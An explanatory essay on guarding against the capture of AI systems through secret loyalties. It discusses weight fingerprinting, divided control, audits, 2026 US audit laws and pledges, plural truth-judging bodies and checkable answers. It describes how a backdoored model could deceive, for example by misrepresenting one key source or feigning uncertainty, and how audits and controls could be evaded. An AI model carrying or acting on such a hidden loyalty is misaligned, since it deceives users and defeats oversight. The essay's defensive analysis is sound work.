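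A digital fingerprint can protect the finished model from undetected changes. As soon as training ends, the company runs the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, through a formula that produces a short code. It stores copies of the code in several safe places. If anyone later alters the weights, the formula will produce a different code, and a routine check will reveal the change. The company would also have to fingerprint the model's standing instructions, because someone could otherwise change its behavior by adding a sentence to them.

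These measures make capture less likely, especially by a single employee or an outsider. They work only if the software enforces them. xAI had a review process in May 2025, and someone got around it. Forethought suggests having a designated team try to sneak a secret loyalty into a model under realistic conditions, to test whether the company's controls hold.

A chief executive is harder to guard against, because the three engineers no longer decide independently when the same person can dismiss them all. Forethought says security has to hold even against the most senior insiders, but admits that a powerful leader could remove many protections. It argues that established safeguards are hard to remove, that removing some requires another organisation's consent, and that leaders may not think of seizing power unless they see an easy opportunity. If outsiders know which safeguards a company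 has, removing one could also alert them.

Staff who refuse to help with a capture attempt need a way to tell outsiders. Forethought recommends secure channels for whistleblowers and protection from retaliation. It also suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent people when asked to help with a coup. If an engineer can quickly reach a court or a legislator, capture becomes both less likely and less harmful.

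Strict divided control would slow ordinary work, because engineers constantly retrain models for research and any retraining could produce a model that departs from its spec. It could also delay urgent repairs, such as OpenAI's Sunday-night edit to curb ChatGPT's flattery. A company could shorten those delays by letting one person restore a version that others had already approved, while requiring several people to approve anything new.

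### Audits for secret loyalties

Audits are the main defence against a loyalty that someone trained into a model before the company fingerprinted it. Experiments so far suggest that auditors need more than conversations with the model to find such a loyalty. Forethought therefore wants auditors to have access to the model's internals and training data, and ideally also the training code, the code that generated the data, the history of changes to both, and related logs. Hiding a loyalty may take unusual techniques, which are easier to spot in the records of how engineers built the model than in its answers.

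In the election story, auditors could search the training data for material about the president and find out who added it. They could also ask the AI about the same decree many times, changing only the name of the president who signed it. If the AI called the decree lawful only when the real president's name appeared, the auditors would have reason to investigate what in its training caused the difference.

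Forethought prefers independent auditors, because a company has an interest in passing its own audit. If the company won't give outsiders full access, Forethought would have an internal team do a deeper audit and outsiders do a more limited one. A chief executive could still control the internal team.

Auditors will probably need AI to help them read so much data, which creates another weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same ones. The effect was often strongest for models from the same company. The grader might also have a secret loyalty, particularly if it came from the company under audit.

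An AI that passes an audit in March can still acquire a new instruction in November. Auditors could publish a fingerprint of the model they examined, and regular checks would then show whether the company was still running that model. But each retraining would need a new audit, or at least a review of what had changed.

### What the laws and pledges of 2026 require

Illinois is the first American state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Starting in January 2028, the requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. A developer that breaks it can be fined as much as $1 million the first time and $3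 million after that.

The engrossed bill's rules on auditors are fairly strong. An auditor and the company it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. Auditors get all the materials they reasonably need, although the company may require them to read these on its premises and restrict their notes. The company must then publish their report with redactions.

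But the audit checks whether the company has followed the law's safety rules, which mostly concern "catastrophic risk". The engrossed bill defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping control. An AI that lies about an election doesn't meet this definition, which also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. People disagree about what is lawful in a constitutional crisis.

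A few of the bill's other provisions come closer to preventing capture. Large companies must describe how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification" by insiders or outsiders. This could help against a rogue engineer, but a chief executive would authorise the change. Developers must also report unauthorised changes to a model's weights within 72 hours, but only if the changes lead to death or injury, and by then the police chief might already have enforced the decree.

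California regulates AI auditors through AB 1405, which became law on 9 September (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The state must set up a register of auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers. Auditors can't accept or negotiate a job with a company while they are auditing it. Lawmakers dropped an earlier draft's ban on taking such a job for a year afterwards. The official summary describes standards for auditors' independence but doesn't mention a requirement to look for secret loyalties. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reports that a companion law, SB 813, establishes how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law.

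On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to having outside evaluators embedded within it. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who is there every day could notice a suspicious change much sooner than a yearly auditor, if the company lets them see its training data and instructions.

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: technical controls, an internal team that tests them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, particularly in cybersecurity and in biological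 and chemical threats. Monitoring alignment could include testing whether a model is loyal to a particular person, but Business Standard's account mentions no requirement to do so.

The accord also creates no common government auditor and no single testing method. This could let companies choose undemanding auditors, but it could also protect them from a president who wanted to put his own people in charge of the audits.

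| Law or pledge | Who would check the company | Binding? | Does it cover secret loyalties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | Yes | Not by name; it covers some tampering with unreleased weights |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors on a state register, from 2029 | Yes, for auditors | The official summary doesn't mention them |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Outsiders working inside Anthropic and OpenAI | No | It depends on the evaluators' access and instructions |
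| White House accord | An internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee | No | Not by name; monitoring of alignment might include them |

Forethought recommended in 2025 that governments use regulation, legislation and their own purchasing rules to require audits for secret loyalties. Illinois has now created much of what such a rule would need, including paid auditors with a right of access, but lawmakers would still have to require those auditors to check for secret loyalties.

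### Several bodies to judge truthfulness

If several official bodies judged whether AIs were truthful, no single person could easily control what counts as true. Evans and colleagues think this might be safer, at least while such institutions are new, but they point out that having more bodies makes it more likely that someone captures at least one.

How well several bodies protect honest AIs depends on how they combine their rulings. Suppose there are three, each with an independent 10% chance of being captured by the president. If any one body can ban an AI, there is a 27% chance that he controls enough bodies to ban an honest one, compared with 10% if there were only one body. The chance falls to 2.8% if a ban needs a majority, and to 0.1% if it needs all three. But requiring all three to agree would also let a single captured body block a ban on a lying AI.

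Those figures hold only if each body is captured independently. A president who can appoint the members of one body can probably appoint the members of all three, so each body's members need to be chosen in a different way. Evans and colleagues also discuss letting the government set the standard and authorise private regulators to enforce it. They suggest this mainly to keep costs down, and a usurper could abuse it by authorising only his allies.

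Decentralised judgement doesn't require appointing anyone. Evans and colleagues mention Wikipedia, open-source software projects and prediction markets, where people bet on whether something will happen and the price reflects their combined estimate. These systems rely on many people, who may live in different countries and be hard to identify, so a president trying to seize power has no obvious person to bribe or arrest.

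The president could still attack these safeguards. Anonymity hides his supporters as well as honest volunteers, so he could pay hundreds of people to edit an article about the election. In a prediction market, he could push up the price of "the count was fraudulent" for a few days, though other people could profit by betting against him. He could also target whoever decides which bets have won. Volunteers can also be slow, as Community Notes showed.

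Forethought suggests that organisations with little money but good incentives could publish evaluations of AI tools built by richer companies. An evaluator with no legal powers can't ban an honest AI, so the president would gain less by capturing the evaluator. Even if he ignored its findings, the police chief could still read them.

### Answers that people can check

Even good institutions may fail to stop a capture in time, so it helps if people's trust depends on evidence they can inspect. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* argues that an AI deserves trust if it is demonstrably competent, makes falsifiable claims, and is honest about what it doesn't know. On request, it should explain which sources and tools it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and what would change its conclusion.

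For example, an AI might tell the police chief that the decree is unlawful because the constitution names a date for the handover of power and no article allows the president to move it. It could add that a supreme court ruling to the contrary would change its answer. The chief, or a lawyer in his office, can look up the article. A captured AI would have to cite an article that doesn't exist, misdescribe a real one, or avoid giving a source, and each is easier to expose than a confident summary.

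Few people check an AI's sources, but others can benefit when someone does. A lawyer who finds a false citation can warn thousands of others, provided they are getting the same answer. Checkable answers therefore limit the harm from capture by exposing it sooner, but they do little to prevent it, except by making a captured AI less useful to whoever controls it.

An explanation can also mislead. The Google researchers note that a model's stated reasoning may be a justification it produced after settling on the answer. They cite research in which people trusted the AI too much simply because it gave an explanation. A captured AI could exploit this by citing ten genuine documents about the election and misrepresenting only the one that matters.

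Stated uncertainty has a similar weakness. Once people expect honest AIs to express doubt, a captured AI can express doubt about a settled result without seeming dishonest. The president may need it to say only that "investigators have not yet reached a conclusion". The chief should therefore ask what exactly is uncertain and what evidence would settle it.

Checking also requires sources that the president hasn't altered. The Google researchers propose "knowledge sanctuaries", collections of material that people have vetted and that libraries, universities and cultural organisations maintain together. If such institutions kept copies of the constitution, the court judgments and the signed tallies, changing the electoral commission's database would no longer be enough to mislead an honest AI. This is one of the few safeguards that would help against forged evidence, but the institutions would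 have to copy the tallies before the president altered them.

Chatbots could also show several personas at once, each with a different perspective or expertise, instead of giving a single, finished answer. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*. Like Gutoreva and colleagues, they worry about relying on one authoritative voice, partly because it narrows the range of views people meet. They also warn that people who can spot an AI's mistakes in their own field may still trust it in fields they can't check. The police chief might catch a mistake about police procedure and still believe what the AI tells him about constitutional law.

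Seeing two sides argue might prompt the chief to look more closely, but the same model typically produces all the personas. If the president's ally controlled that model, he could stage a debate in which a cautious lawyer gradually comes to support the decree, which might persuade the chief more than a plain assertion would. The personas would offer independent checks only if they ran on different companies' models. The proposal is based on a review of existing research and calls for studies of how people use such interfaces.

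The table below also includes signed answers, since the other safeguards do little to stop forged ones.

| Safeguard | Route it closes or narrows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several AIs from different companies | Capture of one widely trusted AI | Shared errors and sources, honest disagreement, and pressure on all the companies at once |
| Public records of changes | New instructions and unannounced updates | The company can publish a false record, and a record of retraining reveals little |
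| Divided control | Changes by one employee or an intruder | A chief executive can overrule staff or remove the controls |
| Audits with full access | Secret loyalties | Auditors may lack access or independence, and the AI can change after the audit |
| Several or decentralised judges of truthfulness | Control of the official standard | One captured body can do harm if it can act alone, and volunteers can be slow |
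| Checkable answers and stated uncertainty | Unsupported lies, and forged evidence where independent copies exist | Few people check, and explanations can create false confidence |
| Signed answers | Impersonation | A captured company will sign false answers |
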